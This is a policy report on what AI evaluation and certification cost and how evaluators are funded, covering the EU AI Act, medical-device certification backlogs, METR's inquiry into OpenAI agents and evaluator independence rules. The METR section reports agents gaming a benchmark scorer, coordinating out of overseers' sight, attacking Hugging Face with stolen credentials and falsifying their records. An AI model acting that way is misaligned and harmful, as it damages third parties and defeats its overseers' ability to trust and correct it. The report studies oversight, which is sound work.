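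#### Estimates of the cost

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. Outside verification was expected to cost another €3,000 to €7,500, or 1.8% to 4.4% of the development cost.

These figures look low for a thorough review. At an assumed rate of €300 an hour, €7,500 buys 25 hours of an assessor's time, which might be enough to read the technical file of a simple product but leaves little time for testing. The estimate also excludes most of the cost of a quality management system, the set of internal procedures that an assessor checks. The study behind the impact assessment, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, estimated that such a system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain.

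In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, used the larger figures to calculate that a firm with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 to put one high-risk system on the market. It also calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that many companies already have a quality system, and that the center reached the €31 billion figure by wrongly applying high-risk costs to AI in general.

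The CEPS reply undermines the total for the whole economy more than the figure for a single firm. A start-up with no quality system would still have to build one, which would cost many times as much as the certificate. The 2026 amendments let all SMEs use a simplified quality system that was previously available only to the very smallest companies, which could save a small firm more than any discount on its certification fee.

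#### Later deadlines

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems, such as biometric tools, now have until December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026. AI in regulated products has until August 2, 2028, a year later than before.

Lawmakers attributed the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national certification frameworks. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards and other support were ready, but the final text uses fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies can now plan for a known deadline, but it will apply even if there are too few certifiers.

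### What happened to medical device certification

The EU has already tried to tighten a certification system while relying on private bodies to supply the reviewers. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and the notified body that certified its quality system did not discover the fraud. Lawmakers then replaced the old medical device directives with a stricter regulation in 2017. It required every notified body to apply again and prove greater expertise, and it required manufacturers to get new certificates even for devices they had sold for years.

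More than 50 bodies had certified devices under the directives. They could apply for the new status from November 2017, but the first was not approved until January 2019. About 20 had qualified when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The number reached 36 by January 2023 and had recovered to about 50 by 2025, around eight years after the regulation was adopted.

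Applications came in much faster. In its January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines, the Commission reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and received 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Lawmakers then gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, if they applied for a new certificate in time.

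In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, manufacturers reported that certification usually took 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as before. In later surveys, companies reported that the cost of getting and keeping a certificate had risen by as much as 100%. The association was campaigning for looser rules, so its members had a reason to emphasize the problems, but the Commission's figures confirm the backlog.

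At least 15% of the small and medium-sized manufacturers in the 2022 survey had no access to a notified body under the new regulation, so they could not get a certificate at any price. About half of all respondents were giving the EU lower priority for launching new devices, and many planned to withdraw existing products. Products with low sales are the easiest to drop, because a certificate costs much the same however many units the company sells.

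The medical device rules already required notified bodies to publish their standard fees and consider the interests of small firms. In August 2022, the Commission and national authorities also asked them to reserve capacity for SMEs. Neither step could increase the number of assessors. A fee discount helps a small company once its assessment begins, but it doesn't shorten the wait and may encourage the certifier to serve other clients first.

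The shortage had one possible advantage. A notified body with a long waiting list loses little when a client leaves, so it can be strict. That weakens the usual objection to letting companies choose and pay their reviewers. However, the shortage harms patients if useful devices disappear, and the pressure to please clients will return as more certifiers enter the market.

### The likely supply of AI certifiers

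A shortage of AI certifiers should be less severe in some respects than the shortage for medical devices. Most high-risk AI systems do not need certification from a notified body. Existing medical devices all had to be recertified at once, but the Act generally exempts AI systems already on the market before the deadline unless their makers change them significantly.

The timetable is still tight. The fastest medical device body took about 14 months to qualify. A certifier that applied in December 2026 and moved at the same speed would be ready in February 2028, two months after the rules begin to apply to biometric systems. To speed up qualification, the Omnibus lets certifiers use a single application where product laws provide for one. Bodies already approved under some product laws may also assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 27, 2026.

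That temporary permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. Manufacturers that apply early can use it, but those that wait for the deadline will need a body with full approval under the AI Act. For AI in medical devices, that body will often be one still working through the medical device backlog, which has extended deadlines at the end of 2027 and 2028.

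New certifiers must hire AI specialists and pay for their own approval before they earn any fees. Few will invest early if they expect lawmakers to postpone the deadline again, and a lack of certifiers makes another postponement more likely. Public grants for training and shared test tools could encourage certifiers to invest earlier, as could a guaranteed minimum income in their first years.

The FRONTIER Act handles the same risk differently. Its IVO requirement would not start until an IVO was available, so companies would not face a duty they cannot meet. But the wait could be long if nobody wants to pay to become the first IVO, and the developers who would have to hire one benefit from the delay.

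## The METR inquiry into OpenAI's agents and the price of an evaluation

In July and August 2026, METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The inquiry provides the best public evidence of what a deep review of a frontier developer costs. No law required OpenAI to let METR in. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI.

### The incident and the inquiry

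In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the tasks were impossible, and that agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

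On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the questions, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behavior. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's plans to prevent another one. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also engaged commercial advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

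Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits.

The extra days changed the findings. On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and OpenAI then added about 200 more. On the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

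OpenAI then invited the team back and gave it a much fuller set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators learned only on this third visit that some agents had faked parts of their own records. Under a fixed-price contract for two days, the reviewer would have had to pay for the other four days itself or publish without that finding.

### Who bore which cost

The investigators spent the credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, which they used to read and analyze the records. They could not run new tests on the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The labor estimate in the table assumes that all three investigators worked full time for the four weeks between the agreement and publication, at $6,000 a week each, including overheads.

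| Cost | Amount | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol | About $400,000 in credits | OpenAI |
| The three investigators | Not published; $72,000 on the assumptions above | METR, from other funds |
| OpenAI's staff, including nine researchers who answered questions in depth | Not published | OpenAI |
| Office space and data collection | Not published | OpenAI |

On these figures, computing cost more than five times as much as the investigators' labor. A payment rule that covered only a reviewer's hours would have met about 15% of the two costs combined. An Illinois audit, which relies mostly on records, would probably cost more in labor than in computing.

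OpenAI chose the reviewer, and there was no invoice to dispute. But OpenAI could control spending through rate limits, which cap the number of tokens a user can process each minute. It set the limit at 40 million tokens at first, 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If tokens cost an average of $1 per million, the first limit would hold spending to $2,400 an hour, and the team would need almost seven days of continuous use to spend $400,000. At the highest limit, it could spend that much in under 17 hours. A law that promises reviewers free computing therefore also needs to set a minimum speed, as the EU's 2026 regulation allows the Commission to do.

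### What free credits do to independence

Credits give an evaluator less reason to go easy on a developer than a fee would. The evaluator cannot pay salaries with credits, so it has no profit to lose by criticizing the developer. OpenAI also could not withhold a final payment because it disliked the report.

The arrangement still made METR dependent on OpenAI's cooperation. The investigators needed permission for each visit, each dataset and each increase in speed, and a reviewer with $400,000 in cash would have needed the same permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against cyberattacks interfered with the investigators' work until OpenAI gave them a version without those filters.

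METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond the basic terms of the inquiry. The investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

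A legal right of access would relieve more of this pressure than a fee would, because the reviewer would no longer need an invitation. METR's general policy of refusing payment from developers removes one source of influence, but METR still needs developers to invite it.

The credits also tied the investigators to OpenAI's models. TNW points out that OpenAI supplied the tool and the funding and was also the subject of the inquiry. Cash could have paid for a competitor's model, but OpenAI would then have had to let that model process the private reasoning of its unreleased system. It might be more practical to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on machines that the reviewer controls inside the developer's offices. Such a model might be less capable, so the reviewer could use it to recheck a sample of the work done by the developer's model.

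### Using AI to read the evidence

AI-assisted review can greatly cut the cost of an inquiry. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor opinion piece *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the amount of text in the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. If a person needs eight hours to read a novel, reading all the transcripts once would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. At $150 an hour, that would cost $12 million, 30 times the value of the credits. Human investigators would read only a selection, but they would first have to know which parts to select. Wijk and colleagues think a similar inquiry without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

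The savings made the work less reliable. Greenblatt called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Some of the errors also favored the attackers. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The agent that analyzed the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

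The investigators also had to consider whether the analysis they got from GPT-5.6 Sol was deceptive, since that model was itself behind about 5% of the attacking agents. They noticed no deception, but were not confident that they would have caught it. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026), in TIME, reports that they warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, whom TNW quotes, criticized the field for using "unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

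The second half of that criticism reflects a problem with how the inquiry was funded. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check. The team searched the full set of transcripts for twelve different kinds of behavior, and had no time to read much of the output from several of those searches. A reviewer that gets free tokens but has to pay for staff has an incentive to order more analysis than it can use. On the assumptions above, two more investigators for four weeks would have cost $48,000, or 12% of the value of the credits.

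Random checks are another cheap safeguard. Suppose an AI makes thousands of separate judgments and 3% of them are wrong. A person who checks 100 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, since 1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95. At half an hour per check and $150 an hour, this costs $7,500. Random checks work well for frequent mistakes but would probably miss a model that lied about two or three crucial events, so people still need to read the evidence behind the main conclusions themselves.

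Albergotti concludes that the tools for overseeing AI may need so much investment that governments have to support it. The inquiry does not show how much, because a reviewer could have spent much of the same budget differently. But it gives legislators a reason to fund better review tools separately, since no single client will pay to develop them.

### Other published prices

Most published prices cover computing alone. They vary so much because a "run" can mean answering one question or working for many hours.

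| Evaluation | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, a science exam | One pass through 198 questions with a model that scored 75% in early 2025 | About $60 |
| The same exam | One pass with a model that scored as well in mid-2026 | About 8 cents |
| AISI's cyber tasks | One run with a limit of 50 million tokens | About $10 on average |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |
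| GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants | One pass with an expensive frontier model | $2,829 |
| PaperBench, on repeating AI research | One pass through 20 papers, in 2025 | About $8,000, plus about $1,300 for grading |

The first two prices come from the cost per question in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The exam covers physics, chemistry and biology, so a reviewer can test what a model knows about biology for almost nothing, at least with multiple-choice questions. Testing whether the model would help an amateur in a laboratory requires volunteers, equipment and supervision, and cheaper tokens do little to reduce those costs.

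The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents under common conditions, spent an average of $1.84 per run. Costs vary widely around that average, as the price of GAIA suggests. PaperBench gives an agent up to 12 hours to reproduce the results of a research paper, and each attempt cost about $400. Repeating every PaperBench task eight times to measure reliability would cost a reviewer about $75,000 for one model.

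Human baselines, which measure how people perform on the same tasks, can cost more than the tokens. For research it published in 2025, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts at software tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time would cost about $250,000. A baseline can be reused for as long as the task remains a useful test, so its cost is closer to a fixed one.

Prices for simulated networks are harder to find. The closest public figures are the EU's budgets for cyberattack tests and agent-testing software. The budgets also cover other services, so they are only upper limits on what the Commission will spend on environments under the two contracts.

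### A yearly bill for one developer

The bill below is for a developer that releases four frontier models in a year. All the quantities are invented. Tokens cost an average of $1 per million, so a routine run of 10 million tokens costs $10, the same as AISI's average.

| Item | Assumptions | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Routine agent tests | 4 models × 500 tasks × 8 runs × 10 million tokens | $160,000 |
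| Hardest agent tests | 4 models × 20 tasks × 5 runs × 500 million tokens | $200,000 |
| AI review of the results | 140 billion tokens | $140,000 |
| Reviewer's staff | 150 person-weeks at $6,000 | $900,000 |
| Human baselines | 50 new tasks × 3 people × 16 hours at $100 an hour | $240,000 |
| Evaluation environment | $2 million to build; lasts two years; five developers share it | $200,000 |
| Total | | $1,840,000 |

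The total leaves out security, insurance and the developer's own staff time, but is still about six times what Brundage and colleagues estimate for the shortest audits. Staff account for almost half of the total and tokens for 27%.

The 400 hardest runs use more tokens than the 16,000 routine ones. A payer looking for savings might cut the hardest runs first, although they are the most likely to reveal a dangerous ability. If the reviewer could not share the environment, the environment's cost would rise to $1 million a year and the total to $2.64 million. An incident that needed an inquiry on the scale of METR's would add about $472,000.

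### List price and marginal cost

The value of free credits depends on whether one measures the reviewer's cost or the developer's. Without credits, a reviewer would pay the list price. The developer bears the marginal cost of processing the tokens the reviewer uses. If some of the developer's chips would otherwise be idle, it pays for little more than electricity. If it has to rent more chips, it pays more. If its chips are fully occupied and it turns away customers, it loses up to the list price in sales.

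The next table uses assumed marginal costs of 5% of the list price with idle chips and 30% with rented ones. Developers do not publish these shares, and the real ones could be quite different.

| Developer's situation | METR's credits | Tokens in the yearly bill | Whole yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully occupied chips (list price) | $400,000 | $500,000 | $1,840,000 |
| Rented chips | $120,000 | $150,000 | $1,490,000 |
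| Idle chips | $20,000 | $25,000 | $1,365,000 |

OpenAI might therefore have given up only $20,000 to provide help worth $400,000 to METR. This is a good argument for requiring developers to supply the computing themselves, since a levy that raised cash to buy the same tokens would cost the industry far more. Such a requirement would also favor developers that own many chips, because a smaller company that rents all of its computing would pay six times as much for the same test as one with idle chips.

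The right measure depends on the rule's purpose. List price suits a conflict-of-interest rule better because it reflects how much the reviewer saves. But if a developer could deduct donated credits from a levy, list price would let it claim $400,000 for a gift that cost it $20,000. Officials could avoid much of the argument by requiring the developer and the reviewer to report the number of tokens and the model used, and applying whichever measure suits the rule.

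The theft of METR's credits in March illustrates the difference. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* explains that $600,000 was the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss. The developer that had supplied the credits lost whatever it cost to process the thieves' requests.

### Why bills can rise while AI gets cheaper

Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate draws on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the $500,000 of tokens in the yearly bill would cost about $38,000 a year later.

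A reviewer will not save that much. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch measured the cost of a set level of performance, not the average price of using AI. Someone who wants last year's abilities can switch to a cheaper model that has them, but a reviewer has to test the developer's newest model at that model's own price.

Reviewers can benefit when they use AI for tasks such as reading transcripts, but METR's experience suggests that many would rather spend the savings on a model with better judgment.

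Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, predicts that total spending on AI will rise for this reason. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. AISI found that agents solve harder tasks when they have larger token budgets, so once reviewers can afford a longer test, they have little excuse for relying on a shorter one.

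Human baselines become more expensive as models improve. METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. If the trend continued for another year, such tasks would take people 3.3 times as long, and the cost of each new baseline would rise by the same factor.

Suppose that in the second year of the illustrative bill, the agent tests use three times as many tokens at the same price, while the cost of AI review falls by a factor of 13. The baselines follow METR's trend, and everything else stays the same.

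| Item | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | $360,000 | $1,080,000 |
| AI review of the results | $140,000 | $11,000 |
| Reviewer's staff | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Human baselines | $240,000 | $790,000 |
| Evaluation environment | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,840,000 | $2,981,000 |

The bill rises by 62% in a year when the price of a given level of performance falls by 92%. Reviewers could limit the increase by timing fewer people on each task or by retiring old tests, but they would have less evidence about the most capable models.

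A law that fixed the budget in dollars at the first year's level would pay for less than two thirds of the second year's work. The law could instead require the developer to supply enough computing for a defined set of tests, whatever the tokens cost. Staff and baselines would still need a dollar budget, which officials would have to revise every year.

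## How AI evaluators are funded and on what terms they take part

METR could investigate OpenAI without charging a fee because donors pay its staff. Apollo Research instead asks the companies it tests to pay a market price, and Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees but publishes the amounts. A law that banned any one of these sources of income would also rule out some of the few organizations that can do the work.

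### Fees, donations and free credits

METR has taken no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, including gifts others make at their direction. Its supporters include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AISI. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, which it uses for research, engineering and evaluations.

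METR's donors have become much more generous. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share of one philanthropic grant at about $17 million. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though this is not an annual budget, since donors may pay it over several years. Koivula and Tlaie worry that philanthropic funding is unreliable. This concern now applies more to small evaluators than to METR, though METR will need new funding when the commitments run out.

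Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates models and builds tools for studying them, relies more on disclosure. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, permits money from developers and their employees as long as Transluce reports it. In 2025, Anthropic employees gave 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees gave 6%, all unrestricted. The companies gave nothing, and Transluce had not yet carried out a paid evaluation. If the employees stopped giving, Transluce would have to raise 61% more from everyone else to keep the same income. The policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so those percentages exclude gifts from people who had already left.

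Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, charges for its work. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price, at least until the field develops something better. Apollo refuses contingent fees and, beyond the fees it charges, takes no grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. An evaluator that charges a market fee can take on another developer without first finding another donor, but it also depends on keeping its customers.

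| Source of support | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fees for evaluations | Has taken none | Allowed with disclosure; none so far | Generally requested, at fair market value |
| Other money from developers | Has taken none | Allowed with disclosure; none in 2025 | Refused from organizations it evaluates |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refused | 38% of 2025 revenue | Not covered by its published norms |
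| Free credits | Accepted | Allowed with disclosure | Not covered by its published norms |

### Government institutes

Brundage and colleagues report that AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. That is more than METR's $71 million at recent exchange rates, and AISI passes some of its budget on to others, including METR. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has substantially fewer resources.

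Publicly funded institutes have no right to see unreleased models unless a law grants it, so they otherwise need developers to cooperate. Governments also tend to focus on the risks that matter most to their own security. A developer that Illinois requires to hire an auditor presumably can't hire the British government's evaluators, so the largest group of specialists in the field adds little to the supply of auditors for hire.

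Public money can also support private reviewers. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recommended more federal support for independent auditing, such as research grants, datasets, computing and easier access to systems. It also recommended that the government be able to run evaluations itself, as a backstop.

### A consultancy with $1 billion to invest

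In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as the first embedded evaluator of its models. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. The pooled or government funding that Anthropic has called for does not exist yet.

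Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so each company is the other's customer. Accenture could survive losing the evaluation contract, but a damaging report might harm a much wider business relationship. It is unclear whether the Illinois ban on financial interests would cover such a relationship.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A large consultancy can meet the financial condition while earning a fee that would make a small evaluator dependent on the developer.

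### Rules that evaluators have proposed

METR, Transluce, the research institute AVERI and five other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and, according to Brundage and colleagues, to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Because AEF-1 relies on disclosure, METR can refuse developers' money and Transluce can permit it under the same standard. Readers of a Transluce report have to decide for themselves how much a 32% share of revenue from developers matters.

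*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that lead auditors hold no direct financial stake in the companies they audit. It also proposes waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, restrictions on selling other services to an audited company, and standard contracts that would stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. Miles Brundage of AVERI led the paper, and its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so several of the people proposing these rules would be subject to them.

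The paper also considers limiting the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least ten of them to meet a 10% limit, or seven to meet a 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues note that there may be too few frontier developers for this to work and suggest that AI might need a higher threshold. An auditor could also meet the limit by selling other services to other companies, which is much easier for Accenture than for a small specialist.

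Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 toward a payment model that avoids direct dependence on the audited company, but they did not choose a specific model. Anthropic's contract with Accenture suggests that progress has been slow.

Brundage and colleagues have more definite plans for increasing the number of auditors. An accreditation programme would have a basic tier and specialist endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. Academics, including graduate students, could train for accreditation and earn extra income from audits. People without accreditation could still do limited technical jobs. A nonprofit overseer, modeled on the body that inspects US financial auditors, would check the quality of audits and could revoke credentials. Brundage and colleagues also want regular public estimates of how many audits the field can carry out, because requiring more than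 that encourages auditors to cut corners.

### What a reviewer weighs before accepting work

An evaluator has to pay its staff enough to keep them from joining the companies they examine. Elizabeth Barnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR competes directly with developers for talent because it needs people who can follow the latest safety research. METR's *Careers* page offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but developers can also offer shares, which an evaluator may be unable to match. The illustrative yearly bill for one developer assumes that specialists cost $6,000 a week. If they cost $12,000, the total rises from $1.84 million to $2.74 million.

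Late payment is most dangerous for small evaluators. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo's staff at about 15 to 20 in January 2026. If an evaluator of that size spent $500,000 a month, a developer that disputed a $2 million invoice for half a year would be withholding four months of the evaluator's spending. An evaluator with no reserves might refuse a job that a large consultancy could accept on the same terms.

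Access can matter more to an evaluator than a fee. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes an earlier period in which developers gave METR computing credits and some non-public access but made no formal commitments. By October 2026, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). At $6,000 a week each, their labor would cost almost $1.9 million a year, which METR's donors presumably pay.

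Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that reviewers mainly need access to people. He says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. The Illinois law gives auditors a right to materials but no express right to interview staff, so a reviewer who shares Chiodo's view might insist on interviews in the contract or turn down the job.

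Some evaluators also have rules about publication. Transluce refuses funding that gives the funder editorial control, and Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research. In Illinois, the developer redacts the auditor's report before publishing it, which could make Transluce and Apollo hesitate. METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic, but the company can require it to redact sensitive information. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". His position would be hard to apply to audits of biological weapons risks or security flaws, because some details are dangerous to publish. An independent arbitrator could decide disputed redactions, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

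Legal risk can deter reviewers. Developers' terms of service forbid many kinds of misuse, so a tester who attacks a model's safeguards may lose their account or be sued. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers could remove much of this risk by publishing rules for permitted tests and promising not to retaliate. They want any legal protection to depend on good practice, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give licensed reviewers almost complete immunity from claims over catastrophes. Under either approach, reviewers would still have to insure themselves against other claims.

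Restrictions on other paid work can turn a profitable review into a loss. Suppose a developer pays $400,000 for an audit. The auditor spends $250,000 on staff and $60,000 on security and insurance, which leaves $90,000. If the law then bars the auditor from a consulting contract with the same developer that would have earned it $100,000 in profit, accepting the audit leaves it $10,000 worse off. The auditor would need a higher fee to make up the difference, and stricter rules would raise that fee further. A specialist that sells only evaluations has no consulting profit to lose.

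A reviewer can damage its reputation by lending its name to a company's safety claims. When Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator, Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, which could revoke whatever authority METR had. A legal mandate would prevent Anthropic from revoking that authority. METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too close. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later published similar findings about OpenAI.

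### Who would qualify under a ban on developers' money

"No money from developers" could mean several rules. The table applies four of them to what the evaluators have disclosed, and each rule adds to the one above it.

| What the law forbids | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees that depend on the findings | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies | Depends on its contract |
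| Any fee or grant from a developer | Qualifies | Qualifies on its 2025 income | Fails if a developer pays it | Fails |
| Donations from developers' employees | Qualifies | Fails | Fails if a developer pays it | Fails |
| Free credits | Fails | Fails if it uses them | Fails if a developer pays it | Fails |

Even METR does not qualify under the strictest version of the rule, which bans compute credits. It could qualify by buying its own tokens, but the OpenAI inquiry alone used about $400,000 worth. A legislature that wants to ban credits therefore has to provide computing some other way or exempt the credits needed for the review itself.

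A law can't require developers to pay reviewers directly while banning reviewers from taking developers' money. The payment would have to go through a central pool or a public budget. Under the Illinois rule, METR could keep to its policy on developer payments only by working for free. Its donors would then be paying for a review that the law requires of a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

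#### Ties that a ban on payments would miss

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members, now twelve, are less independent than they appear. He traces money from wealthy investors in AI companies to evaluators through charities associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement if oil companies were involved.

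Bak-Coleman's map shows connections but doesn't identify cases in which a donor changed a finding. A donor to a charity also has less direct influence than a customer who can cancel a contract. But he is concerned with public trust as well as actual influence, and METR's own policy uses a similar test, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Disclosure helps outsiders make that judgment, but it can't ensure that they will trust the assessment.

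Gyges would apply the standards used for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Because the field is small, the same rule could disqualify many other experts.

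Rules on past employment have a similar effect. In comments quoted by NTIA, Anthropic observed that people skilled at attacking models to find flaws worked mainly in private labs. A long waiting period after leaving a lab would exclude many of them while their knowledge was most current. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. They also note that former employees may be unable to sell shares in a private company quickly, so a strict rule on shareholdings could exclude people who are willing to sell.

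### Two limits on the same small pool

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that nonprofits and government institutes employed a few hundred specialists. They put METR at 21 to 50 employees, so AISI's technical staff alone outnumber METR and Apollo combined. The estimate is probably too low now, since METR has raised a great deal of money and Accenture has entered the field. METR's website now lists 25 technical staff, and the six employees at Anthropic are equal to almost a quarter of that number.

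Demand for evaluators is also rising. Anthropic reports that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) describes a growing number of policymakers turning to evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed the Forum's letter calling for standards. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which would take far more people than most evaluators have.

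Short evaluations need fewer reviewers. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring took one person three weeks, so a few dozen specialists could do many such tests in a year. Embedded evaluation occupies reviewers for much longer.

Suppose there are 300 specialists and 120 of them work for government institutes that do not accept private contracts. Of the other 180, 80 work for organizations that charge developers. If the law excludes those 80 and half of the remaining 100 decline because the pay is low or uncertain, 50 are left. With six reviewers for each developer, that is enough for eight developers.

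| Rule on income | Pay | Qualified reviewers | Reviewers who accept | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on developer income | Low or uncertain | 100 | 50 | 8 |
| Disclosure only | Low or uncertain | 180 | 90 | 15 |
| Ban on developer income | Full and prompt | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Disclosure only | Full and prompt | 180 | 180 | 30 |

With these invented numbers, better pay adds slightly more reviewers than dropping the ban. A legislature could therefore keep a strict rule and still find enough reviewers if it also arranged reliable funding that did not come directly from developers. Funding the 80 excluded specialists this way at $6,000 a week each would cost about $25 million a year, and they could then meet the rule by giving up developers' fees.

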